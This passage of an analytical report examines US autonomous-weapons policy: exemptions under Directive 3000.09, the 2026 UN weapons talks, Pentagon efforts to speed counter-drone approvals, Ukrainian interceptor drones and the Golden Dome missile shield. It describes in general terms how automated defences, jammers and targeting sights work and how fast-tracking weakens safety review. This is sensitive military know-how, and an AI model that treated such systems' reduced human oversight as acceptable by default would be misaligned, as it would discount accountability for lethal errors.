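- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people on them, or ships, aircraft and vehicles with people on board. They must engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people), and must do so for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks";
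- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of jamming.

The second and third cover most automated defences, and both changed in 2023.

| Exemption for supervised defences | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
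| Permitted targets | Anything but people | Materiel only |
| Bases with people | Exempt; no mention of networks | Exempt, even if the weapon is somewhere else on a network |
| Crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles | Exempt for defence from on board | Exempt for defence from on board or over a network |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt on operations |

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is in one way broader than the one for defending crews, because it does not require the defence to be local or the attack to be sudden or massed. A weapon guarding an uncrewed boat therefore has to meet fewer conditions than one guarding a destroyer with hundreds of sailors, which is odd if the exemption exists to save lives when there is no time to ask for human approval.

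The 2023 revision also removed a rule about lost communications. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be unable to pick new targets by themselves when their link failed. A weapon designed to pick its own targets in that situation would now count as autonomous, so the services can build it if it passes the senior review or fits an exemption.

Exempt weapons must still meet the testing rules, the legal requirements and the standard of human judgment, but the three senior officials do not review them. These are the weapons with the worst record so far. A missile defence like Patriot, which has an automatic mode and an operator who can stop it, would qualify for the exemption. After 2003 the Defense Science Board warned against largely automatic operation in skies full of friendly aircraft, but the exemption applies regardless of how many friendly aircraft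 are nearby.

### Three weapons under the exemption

Suppose a gun protects a staffed airbase from drones, firing by itself while a soldier watches. Twenty drones arrive together 40 seconds after the radar detects them, which is both a time-critical and a saturation attack. Because the gun defends a base with people on it and is meant to fire only at drones, which are materiel, it is exempt from the senior review as long as it is "operator-supervised", meaning that its design lets the operator end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". Tracking and firing leave the soldier about one second per drone for decisions, so he or she might stop the gun only after it had hit a friendly helicopter. The gun would probably still count as operator-supervised, because the definition concerns its design and it has a stop button. It would need the review if the Army also intended it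 to fire at people, or if it guarded a depot with nobody there.

A ship's missile system that fires automatically at incoming missiles is exempt too, because it defends a platform with a crew. Since 2023 the exemption has also covered a ship that fires to protect another ship on the same network. The directive does not give a distance for "local", so both a gun that reaches two miles and a long-range interceptor can qualify. A missile used to attack an enemy ship over the horizon would be exempt for a different reason if an officer chose the ship, because it would then be semi-autonomous. If the missile searched for and selected a ship itself, it would need both reviews.

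Interceptor drones are hard to classify because the same aircraft can be exempt from senior review or subject to it, depending on its orders and its radio link. One might take off from a base, fly several kilometres out and ram any hostile drone it finds. If it launches against an attack already on its way and an operator can call it off, it is arguably exempt, since the weapon need not be on the base it defends. If it patrols for drones that might attack later, it is no longer intercepting an attempted attack, and the Pentagon should send it to senior review. Using it to hunt the crews who launch the hostile drones would certainly require a review. If its radio link failed beyond the base, it would also be doubtful whether anyone was supervising it.

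The service developing a weapon first judges whether it needs a review, based on how the service intends to use it. The service has to document why a weapon is exempt, and it can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice. Combatant commanders, who run operations in each region, need specific approval to use an exempt weapon for anything other than its intended use. Human Rights Watch complained that it was unclear who decides whether a weapon needs a review. An exempt weapon goes through only the ordinary approvals. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is trying to shorten those approvals for counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

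### The argument over a flexible standard

Two analysts cited earlier are closely associated with the directive. Paul Scharre recounts in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that he led the group that drafted the 2012 version. Michael Horowitz directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, which receives requests for senior review, and explained the revision to reporters (DefenseScoop, 2023). Their 2015 paper on the loop terms is therefore close to the Pentagon's thinking.

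In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation, or even every function of a single weapon. Automated defences are the best evidence for this. Requiring a person to approve every shot would rule out Phalanx's automatic mode and leave some ships undefended against missiles seconds away. That requirement would not have saved Iran Air Flight 655 either, because people made the decision to fire on it. The directive applies the same reasoning when it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", since a weapon that never fires does not meet those objectives.

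Supporters also value the procedure. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense in 2023 thought the revision had turned a vague review process into one that officials could follow, with a flow chart and a working group. They also noted that it added no major new limits, and critics largely object to that lack of limits. Human Rights Watch called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which took part in Human Rights Watch's review, warned that the directive could make such weapons easier to develop. Gubrud had objected in 2012 that the policy presumed the United States would build and use them.

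The flexibility seems right for air defence, where the time available varies from minutes to less than a second, but nothing sets a minimum level of human judgment. Unless a weapon is exempt, the senior officials have to verify that it allows appropriate human judgment. However, the directive gives them no examples of too little, and the public does not see their decisions.

The directive is also only a policy, signed in each version by a deputy secretary, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. That is one reason a Senate bill would write it into law. The memorandum of June 2026 shows how quickly a president can reopen it.

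People also disagree about whether the definitions still work. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that an update would be enough, though he sees a critical gap in the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. DiNapoli's proposal to drop the loop terms would change little here, because the directive does not rely on them. The definition of "select" causes the most difficulty. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, yet it lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify potential targets and present them to the operator. When software proposes a target and a soldier accepts it within a second, the soldier has selected it in the directive's sense, even though the software did nearly all the work of identifying it. An update could require that the operator have enough time and information to reject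 the proposal. More weapons would then count as autonomous, and some would need senior review.

Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger platoon leader, wants humans to keep making the decision to kill in ground combat. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

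Ramos thinks AI might have helped that day by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He opposes letting it make the decision, because soldiers have to infer intent from context. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and he doesn't think more data will teach a machine to tell which.

His story is weak evidence that people decide better than machines, since he got it wrong himself. It better supports an argument about responsibility, because someone could answer for the mistake. Ramos also concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, and he describes the sky as uncluttered and predictable. That would cover much of air defence, but the concession is too generous. The airspace over Iraq in 2003 was structured, and Patriot units still mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. When small drones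 fly over a town, air defence is closer to the cluttered street that Ramos has in mind.

### Meaningful human control

The main rival to the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is "meaningful human control". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, used the phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a call for states to act on 18 November. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, urged the same standard at the UN talks the year before. Both phrases are equally vague on their own, but the ICRC has listed what meaningful human control requires. Since 2021 it has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would limit the rest by type of target, duration, area and situation, and would require human supervision with the chance to intervene in time.

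The directive and the ICRC's proposal overlap more than the argument between their supporters suggests. Both require limits on time and area, understandable controls and a way to switch the system off. But the directive requires those limits to match the commander's intentions, whereas the ICRC wants rules that also bind the commander. The directive requires a senior review for autonomous weapons that target people, while the ICRC's proposal would make them illegal.

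The base gun could probably satisfy both, because it fires at objects, over a small area, for a short time. The ICRC's demand for timely intervention might still be hard to meet. If the soldier has only a second to decide about each drone, a stop button may meet the Pentagon's definition but would hardly count as control over each shot.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS), chaired by the Netherlands, to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. By December 2025 the group's draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention. It also called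 for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control".

In early 2026 the chair moved this phrase from the draft's section on existing law to its section on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The move mattered because the United States and Russia hold that existing law is sufficient. Support for negotiating on the basis of the draft grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

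The experts adopted their final report by consensus in early September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. They reached consensus partly by removing provisions. According to Washington Post reporting that 谭 relays, American and Russian diplomats had several removed in a closed meeting on the last day. These included requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and that a person review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The Post noted that the Pentagon's own directive contains similar provisions.

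States also disagree about what remains. According to a UN transcript, Turkey stated for the record that "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

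The convention's review conference in Geneva was to decide in November whether those negotiations would start. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. However, the convention's consensus rule allows a single state to block a decision. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by 3:30 a.m.

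The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" with no settled content or legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. In Løvold's account, both countries weakened the text during the week, but the last refusals came from Russia. Three days later, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states wanting binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the convention.

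## The drive to field counter-drone defences quickly

Since 2023 the Pentagon has started several programmes to get drones and counter-drone defences to its forces faster. Many of these defences would qualify for the exemption from senior review. They would still go through the ordinary checks, such as safety and legal reviews, tests and permission to use a system at a particular base, but the Pentagon is now trying to shorten those too.

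### From Replicator to a task force

In August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within about two years to keep pace with China. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, described its funding as uncertain and its details as vague. Officials insisted that humans would always be in control, but outside experts expected people to end up as supervisors. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon under the 2012 directive.

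Replicator delivered less than Hicks had promised. According to press reports, it had delivered hundreds of systems by its August 2025 deadline. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced it late that year, with a budget of $225 million according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for about $54 billion for the group, roughly 240 times as much. Inside Government Contracts puts the request for all drone and counter-drone work at nearly $74 billion. Both 2027 figures are requests, not spending, and they don't show how much would go to counter-drone defences, since the group also buys attack drones.

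Replicator 2, the programme's second phase, was announced in September 2024 and was meant to counter small drones flying over bases. In August 2025 Hegseth closed the joint office that had coordinated counter-drone work since 2020 and replaced it with the Army-led Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401). The Pentagon "must focus on speed over process", he said, as quoted in The War Zone's *New Pentagon Task Force Aims To Accelerate Drone Defense*. The task force also took charge of Replicator 2's funding. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Army to lead Joint Interagency Task Force 401*, this allowed a single office to evaluate commercial products, award contracts, and buy and field equipment.

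Joint Interagency Task Force 401's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months* (2026) claimed "measurable progress" in delivering equipment under Replicator 2, by then renamed Domestic Shield. Six months later, the task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, was more cautious, telling a summit in August that "we've got a ton of work to do" (Vincent, 2026, *One year in, America's counter-drone task force*). Officials were still working towards a national drone-detection network, and several recent incursions over US sites had no public explanation.

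### Langley and Tower 22

Two incidents in the winter of 2023–24 did much to make small drones an urgent concern in Washington. They were different failures, though people often tell them as one story about a military that reacts too slowly.

In December 2023, drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights. Nobody shot one down, and a year later The War Zone's *This Is The New ‘Counter-Drone Strategy’ Just Unveiled By Pentagon* still called the flights unexplained. The drones kept coming back, which gave officers more than two weeks to decide what to do, so slow reactions were not the problem. An automatic gun would not have helped a commander who was unsure whether firing was allowed.

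The main obstacle was authority to act against the drones, which was unclear partly because nobody knew who was flying them or why. Any US base may defend itself against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, but a drone that only hovers and perhaps takes pictures does not clearly meet either condition. Langley is also in a built-up area, where a falling drone, a stray round or a jammed radio signal could hurt bystanders.

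On 28 January 2024 an attack drone launched by an Iran-backed militia hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a small American outpost in Jordan near the Syrian border, killing three American soldiers and injuring more than 40. Troops in the region had been under attack for months and were allowed to shoot at hostile drones, so a lack of authority does not explain why this one got through.

Public accounts differ on what went wrong. In the first days, US officials said that the crew might have confused the drone with an American one due back at about the same time. Later press reports suggested that the drone had flown too low for the base to detect, and that the base relied on electronic defences and had no weapon suited to shooting it down.

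If the first account is right, the crew at Tower 22 in 2024 took an enemy drone for a friendly one and held fire, the opposite of the mistake Patriot crews made in 2003, when they took friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down. An automatic weapon with the same poor identification data would have had the same trouble telling them apart. Its designers could have set it to fire at anything it could not identify. That might have saved the three soldiers, but on another day the weapon would probably have shot down a returning American drone. If the second account is right, faster decisions would not have helped, and the base needed a better sensor and a weapon that could shoot down drones, both delivered sooner.

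### When is it right to hurry?

Both incidents are still good reasons to buy and approve defences quickly, though neither shows that people decided too slowly in the moment. The threat has also grown since. According to CSIS, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukraine in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. That is about 170 drones a day, and no military can afford to answer them all with missiles like Patriot's. In the United States, Atlantic Council's *Don’t wait for a disaster to develop strong US counter-drone capabilities* (2026) used the security effort around the World Cup to argue for expanding defences before an attack forces the change. CSIS argues more generally that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates.

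The strength of this argument depends on where the defence is deployed. Suppose a base suffers *a* attacks a year and the defence stops a share *s* of them. Suppose *N* friendly aircraft and drones pass within the defence's range each year, and it wrongly fires at each with probability *p*. A year of automatic operation then stops *a* × *s* attacks and causes, on average, *N* × *p* wrongful shots. The figures below are illustrative.

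| | Outpost in a war zone | Base in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 4 | 0.01 |
| Friendly flights in range per year | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Attacks prevented, if the defence stops half | 2 | 0.005 |
| Wrongful shots, at 1 error in 10,000 | 0.2 | 5 |

The outpost should switch the system on today. The domestic base should not let the same system fire by itself, though it could still use the sensors and have a person approve each shot. Waiting is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to lower *p*, for example by testing the system against the traffic that flies near the base. A year spent only waiting for paperwork would leave the outpost without the system during two attacks, without improving the system.

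There is good evidence that much of the delay was of that second kind. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) reports on visits to ten sites that had suffered incursions. The office's staff found more than 20 policy documents on using counter-drone systems in the United States, some of which contradicted one another.

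Section 130i of title 10 of the US Code lets the military act against drones at "covered" sites, which must serve one of nine missions, such as nuclear deterrence or missile defence. The Pentagon's policy office and the armed services kept separate lists of covered sites, and the lists did not match. Under a 2020 policy, bases had to buy a system and test it in an operational setting before applying for permission to use it, so they spent the money without knowing whether they would get approval. Contractors guarded the Navy's shipbuilding office in Newport News, and Navy officials said contractors had no authority to operate such systems even at a covered site. A large percentage of installations had no approval to use counter-drone systems.

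In *Countering Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, pointed to gaps in the law and urged the White House to press for wider legal powers and more resources. None of these problems involved artificial intelligence or how fast an operator can react.

Hegseth had dealt with part of this before the inspector general's advisory. On 8 December 2025 he signed a policy that replaced about ten older memoranda. According to *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, from the Department of War (a name the Pentagon has also used since September 2025), commanders may now act beyond a base's fence line, and unauthorised surveillance counts as a threat. That would have removed much of the doubt about Langley. The department also "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria", so that commanders could judge the circumstances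 as a whole.

This solves the problem of authority but makes identification harder. Beyond the fence, a commander will encounter hobbyist, delivery and police drones, and must now decide which of them are spying. Wide discretion suits a commander who has time to investigate, as the officers at Langley did. But with only 40 seconds to decide, a commander will rely heavily on the automated label on the screen.

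### Speed becomes the general rule

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026 applied the same thinking to all military AI. Hegseth wrote that the department had to accept "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. He did not define alignment, which in AI research means that a system does what its makers intend. If he meant it that way, he was treating late delivery as a greater risk than a system that sometimes acts in ways its makers did not intend.

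For counter-drone weapons, the practical measures matter more than that sentence. Hegseth listed test and evaluation, along with contracting and hiring, among the "blockers" the department must eliminate. He ordered a Barrier Removal Board to meet monthly, with power to waive any requirement not set by statute. That power covers Directive 3000.09, since the strategy makes no exception for it. The under secretary for research and engineering runs the board and also takes part in the directive's first senior review.

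The strategy also required the department to measure how fast projects deploy and to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. That pace may be harmless for office software, but one of the seven lead projects is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and testers would have little time with each model if a new one arrived every few months. Another project is to speed up simulation, which could help because simulated trials are one of the few ways to test software at that pace.

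In June 2026 the president's memorandum likewise ordered the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver reported. CSIS notes that it also requires an annual review of Directive 3000.09 after the first update, and requires AI systems themselves to be controllable, meaning that they can be monitored and corrected. CSIS wants the update to cover the software that assigns targets to weapons, as well as the weapons. This matters for air defence because if a command system pairs twenty drones with twenty interceptors and launches them, the interceptors may be simple while the command software makes all the decisions.

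Hegseth then put nearly all smaller unmanned systems under one manager. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), dated 29 June, gives the manager control over counter-drone systems, small and medium drones, and autonomy software, apart from the largest acquisition programmes. JIATF-401 and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group now report to the manager. The same person decides what to buy, sets safety certification standards, judges when a system is ready for mass production, oversees operational testing and can halt fielding.

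A single manager has advantages. The inspector general found problems that arise when nobody is in charge, and a manager who controls both the money and the safety standards can order a fix and fund it. But the manager's success depends on delivery. "Speed of execution is paramount", according to the memo, and the manager reports progress to the deputy secretary every month. The manager also oversees testing, and bad results would reflect poorly on the manager. The memo provides one outside check by having the Pentagon's general counsel approve and supervise the manager's lawyers. The independent testing office is another, but it has lost much of its staff.

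The latest step came on 30 September 2026, when Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", and will both buy and use equipment. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that adapts quickly, not that one type of drone wins wars. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its leaders are Owen West, on leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL.

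In their open letter, reported in *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), they write that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". They propose to measure success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a solution that works at scale, but they don't propose a separate measure of imprecision.

The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A memo dated 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets earlier deadlines of 31 December for talks with Congress on the command's powers and 7 January for a nominee for commander. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but if Congress does not provide it, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. Each service will set up a component of the command, according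 to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026), and *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Army is creating its own command for unmanned systems.

### The "risk of inaction"

Hegseth's counter-drone memo, dated 28 September 2026 and released on 2 October, extends to the people who sign approvals. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, describes it as an enforcement mechanism for JIATF-401. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) sets out the four approvals the memo covers.

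| Approval | What it is for | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to operate | Keeping insecure equipment off military networks | One process for the whole department; days or weeks in place of months for tested systems |
| Radio spectrum | Preventing interference with other users | A review of the process, and software to coordinate requests |
| Weapons safety | Protecting users and bystanders | No repeat review for the same system, configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk |
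| Legal review | Checking that the weapon is lawful | Generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information |

Much of this is sensible. If the Army has established that a jammer does not set off nearby ammunition, the Air Force has little to gain from repeating the work. The weak point is in the safety review, where someone has to decide what counts as a material change. A jammer that is safe on a desert range may not be safe beside a civilian airport, even with the same configuration and purpose. Retraining a classifier may look like a routine software update. Exempt weapons also get no senior review that could catch such changes.

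Hegseth also requires any official who denies a request to write down the reasons and send them to JIATF-401. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. In the version of the memo that Vincent saw in November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

A safety officer with doubts about a new automated gun can refuse it or approve it. Refusing brings the officer some amount of trouble, *D*. Approving brings none now, but a larger amount, *A*, if the gun later causes an accident, which happens with probability *p*. An officer who thought only of his or her own career would refuse when *p* × *A* is greater than *D*, that is, when *p* is above *D*/*A*. If *A* is 100 and the memo raises *D* from 1 to 5, the highest chance of an accident this officer would accept rises from 1% to 5%, even though the gun is no safer.

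Real officers care about more than their careers, and the old incentives were also skewed. Before the memo, an official who refused a request faced almost no consequences, while the people at an undefended base carried the risk. An official who delayed a request for a year would never have had to answer for a drone attack. Recording delay as a risk makes that danger visible to the official, which is plainly right for the outpost in the table above.

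As the Pentagon and Vincent describe it, the memo has no matching label for a hasty approval. A "risk of action" entry, with the name of whoever accepted the risk, would correct this imbalance. Denials also go to the task force, so the officer must explain the doubt to the organisation least receptive to it, because its job is to get these systems into use.

An officer who doubts a system has some protection. The officer can give interim, conditional or time-limited approval when tests support a low or manageable risk, and so could let the gun operate with a person approving every shot until better data arrive. A written refusal also leaves a record, which may help an officer whose warning later turns out to be right. And the memo does not authorise any compromise on public safety. But some of the most serious doubts are hard to set out in writing within 30 days. An officer who suspects that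 a classifier makes rare errors like Patriot's will usually have neither the millions of observations needed to check nor a known failure to cite.

The corrected copy of 5 November changed how legal reviews are handled. In the first version, a deputy general counsel for the unmanned-systems portfolio would help to coordinate the review before fielding, but the corrected one drops that role. The services now send completed reviews to the Office of the General Counsel through JIATF-401's own legal adviser. The Pentagon gave Vincent no explanation, and the change may be purely administrative. The General Counsel's office still receives the reviews, but they now pass through a lawyer inside the organisation that wants the weapons fielded.

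Other departments may turn out to be the more independent check, because those that don't answer to Hegseth can refuse without worrying about how he will record it. *US agencies form 'whole-of-government' pact to counter drone threats* (Singsit, 2026) reports that five federal departments agreed in November 2026 to coordinate their counter-drone operations, with a process for evaluating technologies before deployment. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) presents protection of civilians as part of the agreement.

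### A rifle sight and a jammer

Much of the equipment American troops use against small drones automates a narrower job than hunting targets by itself, despite what the word "autonomous" in these programmes can suggest.

The SMASH 2000L, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, is a computerised sight that fits on an ordinary rifle. Image-processing software detects moving objects in the sight's camera feed and tracks them. The shooter chooses one and locks on to it. The computer uses the target's movement and range to predict where it will be when the bullet arrives. The shooter then holds down the trigger, and the rifle fires only when the barrel is aimed to hit that spot.

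The human is in the loop, so the weapon is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. It solves the problem of hitting small, fast targets, which people do badly, but it does not help the shooter distinguish an enemy drone from a police drone. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers the last 200 metres in four seconds, so the shooter has to identify it before the sight becomes useful.

A photograph in Vincent's report shows US airmen taking a firing qualification with the sight in Wyoming in May 2026, shooting at balloons carried by a drone. This is a reasonable way to teach the drill, but a hit rate against balloons would poorly predict performance against an attack drone that dives or weaves, or against ten drones at once.

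Titan, made by the American company AV, attacks the radio link instead. The Pentagon ordered it in July 2026. Titan's receivers detect the signals between a drone and its pilot, and software compares them with known types. Titan then transmits on the same frequencies to break the link. The drone hovers, lands or flies home, depending on its settings. The operator can see what kind of drone it is before acting, and a mistake usually results in a lost drone rather than a death.

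This method fails against drones that send no signals, such as those that follow a route programmed before take-off or trail a fibre-optic cable. CSIS calls the link to an operator the shared critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, and both Russia and Ukraine are trying to eliminate that weakness. As drones get better at flying alone, jammers become less useful and defenders have to go back to physically hitting the drones. A more immediate problem is that the software may miss or mislabel a type of signal that is new to it, and tests that use only familiar drones will not reveal this.

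### Ukraine's interceptor drones

Ukraine has gone furthest with cheap interceptors, which are small, fast drones that ram a Shahed attack drone or explode beside it. Each costs a few thousand dollars, compared with millions for a Patriot missile.

An interception starts when radar detects a Shahed or microphones pick up the sound of its engine. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, combines this data with civilian reports and helps units track whose drone is where. A crew near the Shahed's path launches an interceptor, and a pilot wearing video goggles steers it towards the Shahed. When the target appears on the interceptor's camera, which is often thermal because many raids come at night, the pilot confirms what it is and closes in. On some models the pilot can then lock on, and software keeps the target in view and steers for the last stretch.

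An interceptor chasing a Shahed has little margin for error. The Shahed cruises at about 180 km/h, so an interceptor flying at 300 km/h takes a minute to gain two kilometres on it from behind, and small batteries don't last long at top speed. Good early tracking, which puts the interceptor in front of the Shahed, therefore helps more than a slightly smarter drone.

In this arrangement the machine helps with finding and steering, and a person selects the target. This fits the wider pattern in the war. CSIS found that target recognition and navigation aids were already routine on Ukrainian drones, but that nobody had fielded a fully autonomous drone. Russia's V2U comes closest. CSIS also reports that a typical strike by a single first-person-view drone involves three to six people. If interceptors need a similar number, a raid of 170 Shaheds would occupy hundreds of people, which would help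 explain the pressure to let one pilot supervise several interceptors.

The published success rates deserve caution because they come mostly from the units that fly the interceptors and the firms that make them, and they aren't all calculated the same way. In a hypothetical raid of 200 Shaheds, defenders launch 100 interceptors. The pilot never finds the target in 20 cases, the interceptor misses in 30, and it hits in 50. The success rate is 50% per launch and 62.5% per attack on a target that the pilot found, but the interceptors stop only 25% of the Shaheds. Although all three figures are accurate, sellers are likely to quote the highest.

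None of these figures includes mistakes. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types, so its interceptors share the sky with many friendly drones. The hit rate against Shaheds doesn't measure how many of those the interceptors bring down. For Ukraine that may matter little, since most of its drones are cheap and a Shahed that gets through can kill a family. An American base next to a civilian airport would need that number before it copied the method, and even more so before it removed the human pilot.

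## Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield

Golden Dome would extend automated defence from a single ship or base to the whole United States. President Trump ordered it in January 2025 as "The Iron Dome for America", named after Israel's defence against rockets. *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026) describes it as a "system of systems" against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. Earlier US defences were meant to stop only a few missiles from countries such as North Korea. Guetlein, a Space Force general, wants a defence that can also expand to counter threats from Russia and China. He says China is building hundreds of solid-fuel intercontinental missiles.

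The plan is narrower for now. According to Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), Guetlein said in September that the priority was an attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" attack, meaning a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The Pentagon wants to connect existing weapons for this purpose by 2028 and add newer ones, such as lasers, by 2035. Guetlein puts the cost to 2035 at about $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that does everything in Trump's order. CBO based its estimate on its own design because the Pentagon keeps the real one secret.

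### The layers and the software that connects them

An intercontinental missile's engines burn for the first three to five minutes, known as the boost phase. Its warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. These figures come from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop a small North Korean attack. The United States already has interceptors in Alaska and California designed to hit warheads in space. The Pentagon has also proposed using the Navy's Aegis ships and THAAD, an Army system meant for shorter-range missiles, as further layers behind them. According to the study, nobody has yet shown any defence to be effective against a realistic intercontinental missile attack.

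Golden Dome would add interceptors in orbit, meant to hit missiles during the boost phase. Twelve companies passed the first ground tests in a competition to build them, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The Congressional Budget Office's design has 7,800 of these interceptors, which together could engage only ten targets at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Three ground sites with 60 interceptors each would back them up, as part of the four-layer system described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

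The command software has to make these weapons work together. Guetlein called it a "glue layer" over the services' existing command systems, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027*, and nine companies are helping to develop it. The programme had held its first two large tests by August 2026, one at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the vice director, said they were meant to validate the software and new links between sensors and weapons, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

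In November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the command system had "passed with flying colors" in multiple tests. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) adds that details of the tests are hard to obtain. Without knowing how many objects the software had to track, or how many were decoys, outsiders cannot tell how demanding the tests were.

Decoys are a particular problem in space, where there is no air to slow a light balloon more than a heavy warhead, so both follow the same path, along with spent rocket stages and scraps of insulation. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies in September for AI that could help. Existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects", according to the request, quoted in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026).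 The new software should display results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two, and produce "confidence-scored alerts" that suit a human in the loop, a human on the loop or an automated process.

Using one score for all three is convenient, but more depends on the score when no person checks it. It will also be hard to know whether the software is right 95 times in 100 when it gives a score of 95%. Developers can train the software on tests and simulations, but they have no recordings of a real intercontinental attack, and an enemy would design its decoys to look like warheads.

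### The seconds left for a human choice

A ship under attack must stop a missile before it arrives. An interceptor in orbit must hit the missile earlier, before its engines have given the warhead enough speed to reach its target. The advantage is that the missile is bright and hot at that stage and has usually not yet released any decoys.

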